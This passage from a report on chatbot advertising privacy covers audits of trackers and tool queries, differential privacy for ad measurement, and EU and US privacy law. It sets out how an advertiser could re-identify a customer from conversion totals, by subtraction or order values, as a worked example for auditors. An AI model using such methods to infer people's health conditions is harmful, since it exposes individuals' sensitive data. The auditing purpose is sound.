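The researchers wrote these queries themselves, so the study covers what the tools return, not what assistants reveal to them. An assistant might ask a tool that sells dinner kits for "low-potassium meal kits" or for "meal kits for someone with kidney disease". To find out what an assistant reveals, testers can build a harmless tool, connect it to the assistant, mention an illness early in a chat, and later ask about dinner. They can then check the tool's log to see what the assistant sent.

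Other tools request more than a query. In *Personal Data Flows and Privacy Policy Traceability in Third-party LLM Apps*, Carrillo, Martin-Navarro and colleagues (2026) found 44,102 data fields in the calls that 5,286 custom versions of ChatGPT make to outside services, an average of about eight per version. Rijo (2026) reports in *Only 14 of 29 AI products let users stop ad data sharing* that MCP has no field for privacy choices, so an assistant sending a query has no standard way to tell the tool's operator which uses of data the user has refused in the assistant's settings.

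### Repeating the test

An outside assessor can repeat the web page tests with a free account and the developer tools built into a browser.

1. **Start clean.** Use a new browser profile and an email address that appears nowhere else. Write down the date, the country, the type of account and the cookie choice.
2. **Plant a marker.** Include an invented word in a sensitive question, such as the name of a made-up clinic. If that word turns up in a request to another company, it must have come from the chat. Write down the title that the chatbot generates, too.
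3. **Do what users do.** Record the traffic from before the page loads. Send the question, wait for the title, open an older chat, share the new one and delete it.
4. **Search every form.** Look for the marker, title, chat address and email in plain and encoded text. Look for hashes of the email as well, after converting it to lowercase.
5. **Name the recipients.** Find out who owns each domain, and report trackers from the chatbot's own company separately.
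6. **Change one thing at a time.** Repeat the test with cookies refused, in private mode, with a paid account and from another country.

Several runs of each setup are better than one. If a chatbot loads a tracker for only half of its visitors, a single run has a 50% chance of missing it, while five runs have about a 3% chance.

The test can't detect data that a chatbot's servers send directly to other companies' servers. Claude and Grok both forward data this way, after the browser sends it to an address that looks like part of the chatbot's own site. The browser's record shows only the request to that address, which an ad blocker may not block. Testers can catch some of these transfers by using a Facebook account with the same email address as the chatbot account. Meta lets users see which businesses have sent it information about them, so the chatbot may be listed even if the browser never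 contacted Meta.

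## Testing whether ad measurement reports expose individuals

When someone buys bread on the bakery's website, the site can also send OpenAI data about the sale, and OpenAI checks whether the buyer had seen the bakery's ad in ChatGPT. The bakery then gets a report of its totals. OpenAI describes these totals to users as "non-identifying", but a total can identify someone if the advertiser knows enough about everyone else in it.

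### What the bakery gets back

Advertisers can see views, clicks, spending and conversions for each campaign, ad group and ad, according to OpenAI's *Measure Results*. Views and clicks refresh about every 15 minutes, while conversions take 24 to 48 hours to appear. The bakery can split its numbers by country or device type and download daily figures. Its software can also request hourly counts of views and clicks, according to OpenAI's developer page *Insights*.

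To count conversions, the bakery has to tell OpenAI about its sales. It can install a tag, the code in OpenAI's *JavaScript Pixel*, that sends reports of visitors' actions from their browsers. Its server can also report each sale directly to OpenAI's server, as OpenAI's *Conversions API* describes. OpenAI recommends doing both.

OpenAI then matches sales to ads. According to OpenAI's *Conversion Measurement*, OpenAI adds a code called a click reference to the end of the ad's link, and the tag saves it in a cookie. When the reference is missing, OpenAI can look for a match using hashed contact details, which the tag can collect from forms on the bakery's site. This form collection became the default for existing tags on 17 August 2026, according to PPC Land's *OpenAI drops 25,000 user floor for ChatGPT ad exclusion audiences* (2026).

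A click-through conversion is a purchase within 7, 14 or 30 days of a click, depending on the window the advertiser chooses. The bakery learns little from totals of these conversions, since the buyer arrived through the ad's link and then gave her name and address.

A view-through conversion is a purchase by someone who saw the ad within the previous day and didn't click it. The bakery can learn something new from a report of these conversions, because its own records don't show which customers have seen its ad in ChatGPT.

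### Two totals, one customer

Suppose the bakery's gluten ad has been running for a month. The report shows a total of 40 view-through orders through Monday night and 41 through Tuesday night. The bakery had only one order on Tuesday, from a regular customer named Ruth, so it can tell from the two totals that she saw the ad in ChatGPT shortly before she ordered.

In the earlier example, people with celiac disease were 25 times as likely as others to see this ad. If the bakery would otherwise have estimated a 1% chance that Ruth had the disease, its estimate should now be about 20%. She never clicked on anything, so she had no reason to think the bakery had learned something about her.

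A busier shop would find it harder to identify one customer by subtraction, but order values can help. OpenAI reports the unrounded value of the sales that followed an ad. Suppose the bakery had five orders on Tuesday, for $18.50, $22.75, $31.20, $38.73 and $44.10, and the report shows two view-through conversions worth $61.48. Only the orders for $22.75 and $38.73 add up to that amount. A shop with 200 orders a day would usually find more than one pair that fits.

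The shop could also request more specific counts. OpenAI lets advertisers invent names for the events they report, and its developer tools return a separate count for each name, for up to 500 names at a time. If the shop gave every order its own name, each count would describe one person. OpenAI may block this, but its documentation doesn't mention it. An auditor could check by making two purchases on a test site, one from an account that has seen the test ad and one from an account that hasn't, and giving each purchase its own event name.

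An advertiser can also compare totals before and after excluding someone. OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* requires at least 25,000 matched users to remain when a campaign both includes and excludes people, but sets no such minimum when a campaign only excludes them. A small exclusion list could expose someone through the ad report, although PPC Land reasons that such a list is harmless because it doesn't aim ads at anyone. If a very specific context hint gets three views a day, and the views stop when the advertiser excludes one phone number, the phone's owner was probably the person seeing the ad. This method is crude because views vary from day to day anyway, and it works only if the ad reaches very few people.

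### Checking for noise and minimum counts

OpenAI's documentation for advertisers does not mention adding random noise to reports or requiring a minimum count. One example report shows 7 click-through and 3 view-through conversions. Advertisers can also filter for ads with fewer than a chosen number of clicks.

OpenAI says it may estimate which ads led to purchases it couldn't match, so the totals may include estimated conversions. These estimates could make a subtraction like the one about Ruth less reliable, and an advertiser can't assume they are absent. But OpenAI uses them to make the counts more complete, and Ruth can't rely on them to protect her.

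The company also forbids these uses by contract. OpenAI's *Conversion Terms* (2026) prohibit combining reporting data in ways that could identify someone. Its *Ad Tools Terms* (2026), published in November, ban using audience tools and their reports to infer sensitive information about any person. These rules plausibly cover Ruth's case, and a large company with lawyers may well obey them. But OpenAI can't see whether the bakery subtracts the figures in a spreadsheet.

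An auditor can test the counts directly:

1. Buy an ad with a hint so specific that only the auditor's own test account is likely to match it.
2. View the ad exactly once from that account, and record what the report shows.
3. Repeat this on several days. A report that stays blank until the count reaches some number has a minimum. A report that shows 0 one day and 2 the next, after one view each time, probably contains noise.
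4. Do the same with test purchases, because OpenAI may treat conversions differently from views.
5. Download the same total several times. If it changes when nothing else has, OpenAI is drawing new noise for each download.

A few repetitions are enough to check for added noise. With a common kind of noise at a fairly protective setting, a rounded report would be exactly right about 39% of the time, so five exact reports in a row would happen only about 1% of the time. An exact "1" would also mean that the report has no minimum count above 1 for that number.

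A minimum count wouldn't have helped Ruth, because if OpenAI hid every count below 25, the bakery would still see 40 and 41. Preventing this kind of subtraction requires adding noise to the counts, and the amount needed depends on how much protection people should get.

### Epsilon caps the likelihood ratio

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a report shows. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) gives the standard definition. Let *D* and *D′* be two sets of data that differ in one record, such as Ruth's order, and let *M* be the method that turns data into a report. The method is differentially private if, for every set *S* of possible reports,

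Pr[*M*(*D*) in *S*] ≤ *e*^ε × Pr[*M*(*D′*) in *S*] + δ

Here *e* is about 2.718, and ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. The number δ is a tiny allowance for cases where the limit fails, and is zero in the simplest methods. The rule must also hold with *D* and *D′* swapped.

When δ is zero, the likelihood ratio, which is how many times as probable a given report is with Ruth's order as without it, can't exceed *e*^ε. Bayes' rule then gives an upper limit on what an observer could conclude about the order, whatever the observer knows about other customers.

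| Epsilon | Highest possible likelihood ratio | Highest probability after starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 1.1% |
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 4 | 55 | 36% |
| 8 | 2,981 | 97% |
| 14 | 1.2 million | 99.99% |

These limits are worst cases, and most reports reveal less. But a company that advertises differential privacy with an epsilon of 14 guarantees individuals almost no protection, so an assessor should always ask for the epsilon value.

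The same scale can describe leaks that don't come from reports. A click on the bakery's gluten ad had a likelihood ratio of 50, the maximum for a report with an epsilon of 3.9.

### Adding noise to a total

The Laplace mechanism is the simplest way to achieve this for a count. It adds a random number *x*, which is usually small and can be positive or negative, with probability density

(ε ÷ 2Δ) × *e*^(−ε|*x*| ÷ Δ)

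Δ is the most that one person can change the total. If each customer counts once, Δ is 1.

Suppose epsilon is 1 and the bakery doesn't know whether the true total is 40 (without Ruth) or 41 (with her). A report of 41.3 is 1.3 away from 40 and 0.3 away from 41, so it is *e*^(1.3 − 0.3), or about 2.7, times as likely if Ruth is in the total as if she isn't. A report of 40.4 gives a ratio of *e*^(0.4 − 0.6), or about 0.82, which is slight evidence that she isn't in the total. The ratio can't exceed *e*, or about 2.7, because a report's distances from 40 and 41 never differ by more than 1.

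The average error is Δ ÷ ε, which here is one order. That is 2.5% of 40 orders but only 0.025% of 4,000, so the noise barely affects counts for large advertisers. The error is proportionally larger for sales totals. If the platform counts at most $100 per customer, Δ is 100 and the average error is $100, or about 8% of the total for 40 orders of $30 each.

The protection weakens each time the platform releases another report about the same people. Epsilons add up, so ten reports at 0.5 each have a combined epsilon of 5. Repeated reports weaken the protection because their noise averages out. If the bakery could download the same total 100 times at an epsilon of 1, with new noise each time, the average would be within about 0.3 of the true count 95% of the time. A platform can prevent this by drawing the noise once and reusing it for every download.

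That doesn't solve the problem for totals that keep changing. OpenAI refreshes views and clicks about 96 times a day. If it added new noise each time with an epsilon of 0.1, the combined epsilon for someone who saw the ad could reach 9.6 within a day, raising the cap to about 15,000. Platforms that use differential privacy therefore set a privacy budget, which is a maximum for the combined epsilon, and stop answering an advertiser who reaches that maximum. OpenAI would probably have to refresh its reports less often.

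In 2011, the cryptographers Yehuda Lindell and Eran Omri proposed noise of this kind as an answer to Aleksandra Korolova's attack on Facebook. Her attack depended on distinguishing a report of no views from a report of some views, and noise blurs that distinction. But noise sized for one view protects people less if they see the ad many times. If the noise gave an epsilon of 1 for one view and Facebook showed the target the ad 20 times, the combined epsilon would be 20 and the cap would be about 485 million. To keep epsilon at 1, the platform would have to count each person only once or add 20 times as much noise.

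### Chrome's epsilon of 14

With the Laplace mechanism, someone must hold the true total before adding the noise. Randomized response, which survey researchers have used since the 1960s to ask about embarrassing matters, adds the noise to each person's answer instead. Each person's device answers truthfully with probability *p* and gives the opposite answer otherwise, where

*p* = *e*^ε ÷ (1 + *e*^ε)

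At an epsilon of 1, *p* is 73%. A "yes" is then 2.7 times (0.73 ÷ 0.27) as likely from someone whose true answer is yes as from someone whose true answer is no.

Suppose 10,000 people saw an ad and 200 of them bought something. About 2,782 devices will report a purchase, most of them falsely. Because the platform knows *p*, it can use this total to estimate that there were 200 buyers, with a standard error of about 97. The Laplace mechanism has a standard error of 1.4 at the same epsilon, so it is much more accurate, but it requires trusting someone with the true answers.

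Google's Attribution Reporting, a feature of the Chrome browser, let advertisers measure conversions without third-party cookies. Some of its reports described individual views and clicks, and it applied a form of randomized response to these with an epsilon of 14. For views, Chrome replaced the true report with one chosen at random from three possible reports about once in 400,000 times.

Chrome also protected people by putting very little detail in these reports and sending them late. It offered separate summary reports, to which a protected server added noise. But the epsilon on the individual reports was so high that the formal guarantee provided almost no protection. Google announced in October 2025 that it would end both Attribution Reporting and Topics.

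### Budgets kept on each device

Chrome's system had a second weakness because it separately protected each event, such as one ad view and the purchases that followed. If someone saw the bakery's ad on ten days, the ten events together could reveal more about them than any one event.

In *Cookie Monster*, Tholoniat, Kostopoulou and colleagues (2024) proposed protecting everything a device does in a fixed period, such as a week. In their design, Ruth's browser saves a record of each ad she sees. When she buys bread, the bakery's site asks her browser for a report. The browser checks its records for the bakery's ads and sends back an encrypted report that the bakery can't read. The bakery sends many such reports to an aggregation service, which adds them up and returns a noisy total.

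The browser also keeps a privacy budget for each website and each week. A traditional system would deduct from Ruth's budget for every report, but her browser deducts only for weeks in which she saw a relevant ad, and it deducts less for small purchases. If the bakery requests an epsilon of 0.5 and counts at most $100 per purchase, the browser deducts 0.15 for a $30 order. Because most people who buy something saw no relevant ad, their budgets last longer and advertisers get more reports. When a week's budget runs out, the browser leaves that week's ads out of the report without telling the website, because a refusal would reveal something about what Ruth had done.

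In the researchers' tests, queries were 1.16 to 2.88 times as accurate as those run on a version of Chrome's system adapted to protect the same unit. A rival design from Meta and Mozilla, which kept budgets on central servers, used them up very early.

Several of the same researchers later found a flaw in this guarantee. *Big Bird* (Tholoniat, Caulfield and colleagues, 2025) proved that separate budgets for each website don't fully limit what each website learns, even if the websites never cooperate. Suppose a shoe shop and a hat shop bid for the same ad space on a news site. The shoe shop changes its bids after reading its own reports, which affects the ads people see. The hat shop's data therefore partly depend on what the shoe shop learned. In the worst case, the extra leakage grows with the number of websites.

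A privacy budget that all websites share can also leak information. Suppose many companies request a second report only when the first shows a high number. The budget then runs out more often when the number is high, so a new company can learn about the number from how its own requests fail.

The researchers' solution was to make a budget shared by all websites the main guarantee, but anyone can use up that budget. With a limit of 1 per website and 8 overall, a malicious page could send a visitor through eight fake websites and exhaust the day's budget, leaving honest shops with empty reports. Big Bird prevents this by limiting how much budget the sites that show ads and the sites that sell things can each use, and by letting one user action, such as a tap, bring in only two or three new websites.

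Tholoniat and colleagues tested this on data from Criteo, one of the companies that sells ChatGPT ads. They reconstructed 1.4 million devices with 4.6 million ad views, gave each website an epsilon of 1 per device per day, and set the overall epsilon limit at 8.

| System | Median error without an attack | Median error when an attacker drains budgets |
|---|---|---|
| Budgets for each website only | 5.2% | 5.2% |
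| Shared budget without Big Bird's limits | 5.2% | 48.5% |
| Big Bird | 5.2% | 5.5% |

An attacker who knew how much budget every device had left could raise Big Bird's error to 28.6%. The researchers consider such an attacker unrealistic and treat the result as a worst case.

These errors are for large advertisers. The test covered 526 advertisers with at least 100 conversions a day and combined about ten days of conversions at a time. If the bakery had three conversions a day, split across five categories, each category would have six after ten days, and the average error at an epsilon of 1 would be about 17%. Sellers of products for rare conditions are often small, so they would get the least accurate reports, and information about their customers is the most sensitive.

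An overall epsilon of 8 isn't small, since it allows a likelihood ratio of up to 2,981 for one device on one day. Someone with a phone and a laptop has two budgets, and both reset daily, so privacy loss about a lifelong condition such as celiac disease can add up across devices and days. Over 30 days, the formal limit for one device rises to an epsilon of 240, which is too high to rule out any inference. Most devices would stay far below that limit. The median device in the data had only two ad views and four conversions, and a device with no relevant ads loses no privacy.

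### What each design protects

| Design | Unit it protects | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome's individual reports | One ad view or click and what follows | 14 |
| Cookie Monster | One device's activity in a period such as a week, separately for each website | A limit for each website |
| Big Bird | One device's activity in a period, across all websites | 8 overall and 1 per website, per day, in the test |
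| ChatGPT's reports | None documented | None documented |

None of these designs protects a person across all devices and for all time. Epsilon values can't be compared without knowing the unit each one covers. For someone who sees an ad 20 times in a day, an epsilon of 1 per view can give weaker protection than an epsilon of 8 per day.

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, is developing a common version of ad measurement for all browsers. W3C's *First Public Working Draft* described a browser feature that gives advertisers totals with added noise, using an aggregation service that the browser trusts. The current draft, W3C's *Attribution Level 1* (2026), dated 10 September, adopts Big Bird's method of managing budgets and adds a section on the flaw in separate budgets. Two of the draft's editors also co-wrote Big Bird, so this isn't independent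 approval, although the changes went through W3C's public process.

The draft was in wide review in August, an important step toward a finished standard. According to the proposal in W3C's *WG New Spec*, during a design review in June, the developers of Chromium, Mozilla and WebKit, which are behind Chrome, Firefox and Safari, had all worked on early versions. None had yet taken a formal position.

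*What Happens When The Attribution Cartel Meets Advertising's Halo Effect* (2026), a column in AdExchanger, argues that the standard would let the major platforms control how everyone measures ads. Digiday reported a reply from Aram Zucker-Scharff of the *Washington Post*, a co-chair of the W3C groups, who stressed that many parties take part in the process. The objection has some force, because browser makers would decide the budgets and which aggregation services to trust. But without a standard, each platform measures its own ads by its own rules, as OpenAI does now.

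Even a finished standard might not cover ChatGPT, because a browser can record only the ads it displays and many people use ChatGPT's mobile apps. OpenAI could copy the approach on its own servers by counting each person once, adding noise and publishing its epsilon. Users would have to trust OpenAI with the exact totals, which it already has.

### What private reports leave out

If OpenAI adopted all of this, with an epsilon of 0.1 and one privacy budget per person, it would protect Ruth from the subtraction, but most of the other leaks would remain.

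Differential privacy for reports doesn't affect why an ad appeared. OpenAI could still choose the gluten ad from a chat about a diagnosis, and the bakery would still learn as much from a click as before. The W3C draft supports only measurement, not targeting. Tholoniat and colleagues note that others dispute this choice, but defend measurement as a sensible starting point because it can be separated from targeting.

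It also doesn't limit what the platform knows, and the platform learns more through conversion measurement. For each sale, a shop's server can send OpenAI the time, the amount, the name of each product, hashed contact details, the customer's postal code and an unhashed IP address. OpenAI recommends sending all conversions, not only those with a click reference. OpenAI can therefore learn about purchases by people who never clicked an ad, and probably by some who never saw one.

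The *Ad Tools Terms* forbid sending data about health, financial distress, sexual orientation and other sensitive matters, but a product name like "gluten-free starter box" or "folic acid, 90 tablets" can suggest a health condition without naming one. OpenAI says it doesn't currently use data from the server link to personalize anyone's experience, and that it would respect opt-outs if it started. An auditor can't check that promise directly, but can check some of what shops send. The auditor could visit the sites of companies that advertise in ChatGPT, enter a test email address in a form, add a sensitive product to the basket, and search the browser's requests to OpenAI for the address and the product. This wouldn't detect data sent from a shop's own server.

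Differential privacy also permits true conclusions about groups. Suppose a differentially private study finds that a third of the people who click gluten ads have celiac disease. The bakery can apply that finding to a visitor who arrives next week, even though her data was never in the study. Differential privacy can't prevent this and isn't meant to. It only limits how much taking part in a study changes what others can learn about her, and she didn't take part. Someone who objects to the conclusion itself needs a different remedy, such as a ban on acting on it.

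### Private summaries of conversations

Differential privacy might also offer a middle way between the prompt-level reports that advertisers want and telling them nothing about the conversations.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system built at Google that summarizes how people use a chatbot. The system groups similar conversations using a differentially private method, extracts keywords for each group with noise added to the counts, and summarizes each group. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google researchers applied the method to people's requests to the company's image generator, Nano Banana, without seeing any individual conversation. According to that paper, an attack designed to detect whether a conversation was in the data revealed little in earlier tests, and evaluators preferred some of Urania's summaries to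 ones made without the privacy protection.

Unlike Clio, a similar system that Anthropic developed to study how people use Claude, Urania offers a formal privacy guarantee. *CLIOPATRA* examines how to extract private information from the kind of summaries Clio produces. Removing names and asking a language model to leave out personal details may work most of the time, but it doesn't guarantee any limit on what a determined attacker can learn.

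OpenAI could use a system like Urania to tell an advertiser, for example, that most of its ads appeared in conversations about baking. It could also publish summaries of the sensitive conversations in which ads appeared, which would give outsiders their first direct evidence of how often its filter fails. The system would omit small groups or obscure them with noise, so the summaries might never show failures affecting people with rare diseases. An assessor would also have to check whether the privacy guarantee covers each conversation or each person. A guarantee that covers one chat would give much less protection to someone who wrote 50 chats about the same illness.

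These summaries could make the problem with clicks worse. Suppose OpenAI told the bakery, with perfect differential privacy, that 60% of the conversations showing its gluten ad were about a recent celiac diagnosis. The summary would not expose anyone in it, but the bakery would be able to infer much more about the next person who clicked.

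## Judging the findings against privacy law

If the bakery infers from a click that a visitor probably has celiac disease, whether that inference counts as health data depends on where the visitor lives. In the European Union it often does, because the EU's highest court has interpreted the law broadly. In the United States it depends on the state, what the company promised and what it did with the data. All of the rulings and enforcement cases below came before ads appeared in ChatGPT, so they can only be applied to chatbots by analogy.

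### What Article 9 protects

Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) bans the processing of data that reveal someone's racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership. The ban also covers genetic data, biometric data that identify a person, and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation. "Processing" includes almost anything a company does with data, such as analyzing a chat with software. For advertising, the only realistic exception is the person's explicit consent.

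Debt isn't on Article 9's list. If the woman who missed two card payments lives in Spain, only the GDPR's ordinary rules protect her, and those sometimes let a company rely on its own legitimate interests instead of her consent. Article 9 probably also explains why Meta's rules leave out money troubles. All seven subjects that Meta says it won't use for ads appear in Article 9, and Meta seems to have applied this European list to users elsewhere.

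### Three rulings on facts that nobody stated

In *Vyriausioji tarnybinės etikos komisija* (2022), usually called OT, the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) had to decide whether the name of an official's spouse or partner was sensitive data. A Lithuanian law required the heads of publicly funded bodies to declare their private interests, and an ethics commission published much of each declaration online. The declarations could include that name, from which a reader could often tell whether the official was gay.

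Article 9 covers data "revealing" political opinions but data "concerning" health or sexual orientation, and "concerning" might seem to require a more direct link. The judges treated both kinds of data the same way, partly because the GDPR itself defines health data as data that "reveal" a person's health status. They held that data are sensitive if someone could work out the sensitive fact from them by comparison or deduction.

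*Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (CJEU, 2023) arose after Germany's competition authority objected to Facebook collecting records of its users' visits to other websites and apps and linking them to their accounts. The court said that such visits can reveal sensitive facts even if the user types nothing. It also said that the GDPR's ban on processing sensitive data applies whether or not the information is correct, whether or not the company was looking for it, and whether it concerns the user or somebody else. Visiting a website doesn't make the visit public, so Facebook couldn't use the exception for facts that people have "manifestly made public".

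The third ruling came from a dispute between two German pharmacists. One sold pharmacy-only, non-prescription medicines on Amazon, and the other sued him. The German court was unsure whether the orders were health data, since customers might be buying for someone else. Advocate General Szpunar advised the CJEU that they were not (Fratini, 2024). In *Lindenapotheke* (2024), however, the judges held that a name, an address and the details of the medicine together are health data, even if the customer is probably, but not certainly, the patient.

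They also let EU countries allow competitors to sue over breaches of the GDPR. In a country with such a law, a rival could sue the bakery over its gluten ad, and no customer would have to reveal her illness by complaining.

### What the rulings mean for tests of chatbots

Article 9 covers data that can reveal someone's health by deduction, so a finding that chats are enough to infer a health condition is already legally significant. A platform has a weak defense if it replies that being able to make the inference doesn't mean it does.

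The rulings also cover people whom a probability test can miss. In the invented pregnancy example, the ban would protect the users who asked all three questions but weren't pregnant. It would also protect the wife of the man who asked the questions on her behalf, if the platform could identify her.

The judges have not said how probable an inference must be to count as sensitive data. In the hypothetical audit, users labeled "low-sodium food" were ten times as likely to have kidney disease, and users labeled "home cooking" were twice as likely. A medicine is stronger evidence than either label because it has a known medical use. A court might treat "low-sodium food" as health data but not "home cooking", and the rulings do not show where between them the threshold lies.

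### Unpersonalized ads in Europe

In the European Economic Area and Switzerland, where OpenAI hasn't introduced personalized ads, an ad depends mainly on the current chat, so Monday's chat about chemotherapy can't help choose Tuesday's ad. Article 9 is still a problem, because the current chat can reveal an illness by itself.

If a kidney patient in Lyon asks for low-potassium recipes and sees an ad for ready meals, OpenAI's ad system has processed a request that can reveal her disease. She hasn't made that information public, since a private chat is even less public than a visit to a website. It is also hard to see how she consented. In *Lindenapotheke*, the CJEU described explicit consent as agreement to particular uses whose purposes the company has explained accurately, fully and understandably, and a request for recipes doesn't meet that description.

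OpenAI's best defense is its filter, though it helps less when someone only implies her disease. The defense also depends on when the filter runs. In the Facebook case, the CJEU ruled that when a company collects data in one block and can't separate the items at the time, the ban covers the whole block if one item is sensitive and no exception applies. A long thread about a dinner party, with a guest's diagnosis in the fortieth message, could be such a block. An assessor should therefore ask OpenAI whether the filter runs before the thread reaches the ad system or only before the user sees the ad.

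In 2024 the court also held that a social network can't use all the personal data it has obtained for targeted advertising without limits on time or type, as Mondaq's *Data protection judgment in case C-446/21 Maximilian Schrems v Meta Platforms Ireland* reports. If OpenAI brings personalized ads to these countries, using years of chats and memories to target those ads would raise the same objection.

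The rulings also help explain why Meta excluded the EU when it began using Meta AI chats for ads, since a system without an opt-out falls far short of explicit consent.

The EU's Digital Services Act adds a stricter rule. Article 26(3) bans online platforms from showing ads based on profiling that uses the special categories of data in Article 9 of the GDPR, even if the user consents. Profiling means automated processing that evaluates things about a person, such as their health or interests. The act defines online platforms as services that store what users provide and spread it to the public at their request, as Facebook and Instagram do. Private ChatGPT conversations aren't spread to the public, so the ban probably doesn't cover ads shown beneath them, though it might cover features that let users publish their own chatbots or chats. Classifying ChatGPT as a search engine wouldn't bring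 it under Article 26 either, because the act treats search engines separately.

If Meta used chats to choose ads for feeds in the EU, the ban would apply because the ads appear on a platform. Oddly, if OpenAI showed the same ad right below a revealing chat, only the GDPR would apply.

### GoodRx, BetterHelp and Flo

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 9. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) relies mainly on Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans unfair and deceptive business practices.

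In 2023, the FTC brought a case against GoodRx, a service that helps people find cheaper prescription drugs. According to its complaint, GoodRx compiled lists of users who had bought particular drugs, such as those for heart disease and high blood pressure, and uploaded their email addresses, phone numbers and advertising identifiers to Facebook to show them ads. Being on a list disclosed a probable illness, even though the upload contained no doctor's notes. GoodRx agreed to pay $1.5 million and to stop sharing health data for advertising.

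The case against BetterHelp, an online counseling service, followed a month later and ended with a $7.8 million settlement. BetterHelp had given Facebook and other companies the email addresses of people who visited or signed up, after promising to keep their data private. Each address suggested that its owner was looking for therapy. BetterHelp had hashed the addresses, but the FTC alleged that the company knew Facebook could still match them to its own users.

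Both cases apply closely to the customer lists that advertisers can now upload to ChatGPT. A pharmacy that uploaded a list of customers who bought blood pressure drugs would be repeating what GoodRx did. Neither hashing nor OpenAI's minimum of 25,000 matched users would change that, because the disclosure happens when the platform receives the list.

Event names can do the same. Flo, an app for tracking periods and pregnancies, contained Facebook software that reported what users did in the app under names Flo had chosen. The FTC noted one of these names, "R_PREGNANCY_WEEK_CHOSEN", in its own 2021 case against Flo. In August 2025, a federal jury in San Francisco found that Meta had violated a California privacy law that prohibits eavesdropping on confidential communications without consent. Flo and Google had already settled. Meta disputed the verdict and said it was considering its legal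 options.

Meta argued that it didn't want this information and that its terms forbade developers to send it. OpenAI has a similar rule for the sales data that shops send it, and it also lets advertisers name their own events. The jury's verdict doesn't bind other courts, and California's eavesdropping law has requirements of its own. Still, the verdict suggests that a platform can't rely on its terms alone if its tools keep collecting what the terms prohibit.

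OpenAI's promises to users matter under Section 5 too. On its help page, OpenAI says ads can't appear near sensitive topics, "including personal health, mental health, or politics". Its policy for advertisers is narrower, excluding sensitive health conditions and significant distress but not every question about the user's own health. A chat about the user's own hay fever might therefore be off limits to ads under the help page but open to them under the advertiser policy. If a tester finds ads beside such chats, the mismatch could support a deception complaint even if the filter worked as intended.

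### Washington and Maryland

Some states have gone further. Washington's My Health My Data Act has applied to most companies since March 2024. It requires consent to collect health data beyond what a requested service needs, separate consent to share the data, and a signed authorization to sell them. Individuals can sue companies that violate the act.

The act covers health information that a company derives from other data, and it names proxies, inferences and machine learning. The state attorney general's guidance gives the example of a retailer that assigned shoppers a pregnancy score based on their purchases. Under the act, the score is health data even though the purchases aren't. The act would also cover an inference that someone has kidney disease, based on their requests for recipes.

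Maryland's Online Data Privacy Act took effect in October 2025 and has applied to companies' handling of data since April 2026. It bans the sale of sensitive data and lets a company collect or use such data only if that is strictly necessary for a product or service the person asked for. Users don't ask ChatGPT for ads, so using a health condition to choose one would be hard to defend. The state's attorney general enforces the act. Like European law, the act doesn't list debt as sensitive data.

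Both states' definitions depend on how the company uses the information. Washington covers an inference that a company uses to link a person to a health condition, and Maryland covers data that a company uses to identify someone's health status. The CJEU requires only that the data could reveal a person's health condition. Showing that a model can infer celiac disease from chats would therefore matter to a European regulator, but a regulator in Washington or Maryland would also need evidence that the platform used the inference, such as stored labels or differences in ads.

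### The letter about Meta's chats

On 30 October 2025, 36 organizations, including the Center for Digital Democracy, Public Citizen and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the FTC to stop Meta from using AI chats for ads. EPIC published the request as *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025).

The letter relied partly on the FTC's 2020 order against Facebook, which requires the company to assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice, document its safeguards and undergo an independent assessment every two years. The groups asked the FTC to say whether it had reviewed the risk assessment for chat-based ads. They argued that the practice violated Section 5 because it was deceptive, since people don't expect private chats to be used for ads, and unfair, since users couldn't reasonably avoid the harm. They also asked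 the FTC to finalize a 2023 proposal to bar Meta from making money from minors' data.

The deception argument is weaker because Meta announced the change ten weeks ahead and began notifying users on 7 October. Roytburg (2025), in *Meta just tied your private AI chats to its ad business*, reported that Meta called the change a "natural progression" of its personalization. Christy Harris, a Meta privacy manager, said people already assumed that their chats influenced ads. If so, they were wrong at the time, and their assumption didn't mean they had agreed to it. The unfairness argument seems stronger. Meta could reply that anyone can avoid the harm by not using the assistant, but it has built the assistant into apps that people use to talk to their friends.

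The FTC didn't suspend the plan, and Meta went ahead on schedule. The order may still be useful because it requires a risk assessment, which would show what Meta knew about sensitive inferences before the plan took effect. Outsiders can't see that document unless the FTC releases it.

Some critics want new rules instead of new cases. In *Advertising Will Change AI*, posted on the site of CIPPIC, a Canadian internet law clinic, dfewer argued in June 2026 that OpenAI sells what conversations reveal about people, not the conversations themselves. dfewer proposed allowing only ads based on context unless a user opts in to profiling, and requiring independent audits. Europe's version of ChatGPT ads already resembles the first proposal.

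### Sorting the findings

The table shows how privacy law might apply to the findings from each kind of test. These are interpretations of the laws and cases above, and no court has yet confirmed them for chatbots.

| Finding | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Models can infer a disease from someone's chats | The chats are probably health data | Not a violation by itself |
| The platform stores "kidney disease" as an ad topic | Unlawful without explicit consent | Health data in Washington and Maryland |
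| An ad appears below a chat in which someone discloses an illness | Strong evidence that the ad system processed health data | Possible deception if the company promised otherwise |
| A click tells a lender that someone is probably in debt | Ordinary GDPR rules | General rules on unfairness and deception |
| A tracker receives a chat title that names a disease | Disclosure of health data, which needs explicit consent | Close to the facts of GoodRx and Flo |
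| Two totals show that Ruth saw the gluten ad | Personal data for the bakery, and perhaps health data | Conflicts with the promise of "non-identifying" totals |

### Should every inference count?

In November 2025, a leaked European Commission draft proposed to overturn the broad reading as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU data rules. *Text of the internal draft amendments on the GDPR and ePrivacy* (2025), from the Austrian privacy group noyb, sets the old and new wording side by side. Under the new wording, Article 9 would have covered only data that "directly reveals" a sensitive fact about a specific person. According to PPC Land's *European Commission proposes major GDPR changes for AI and data processing*, the draft's explanatory text required certainty about the person and excluded facts worked out by comparison or deduction.

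That test would exempt nearly everything an assessor could find in chatbot ads. The bakery is 34% sure about a visitor, and the platform in the pregnancy example is 55% sure about a user. Only a person who stated her condition outright would still be protected, and the filter is best at catching chats like hers.

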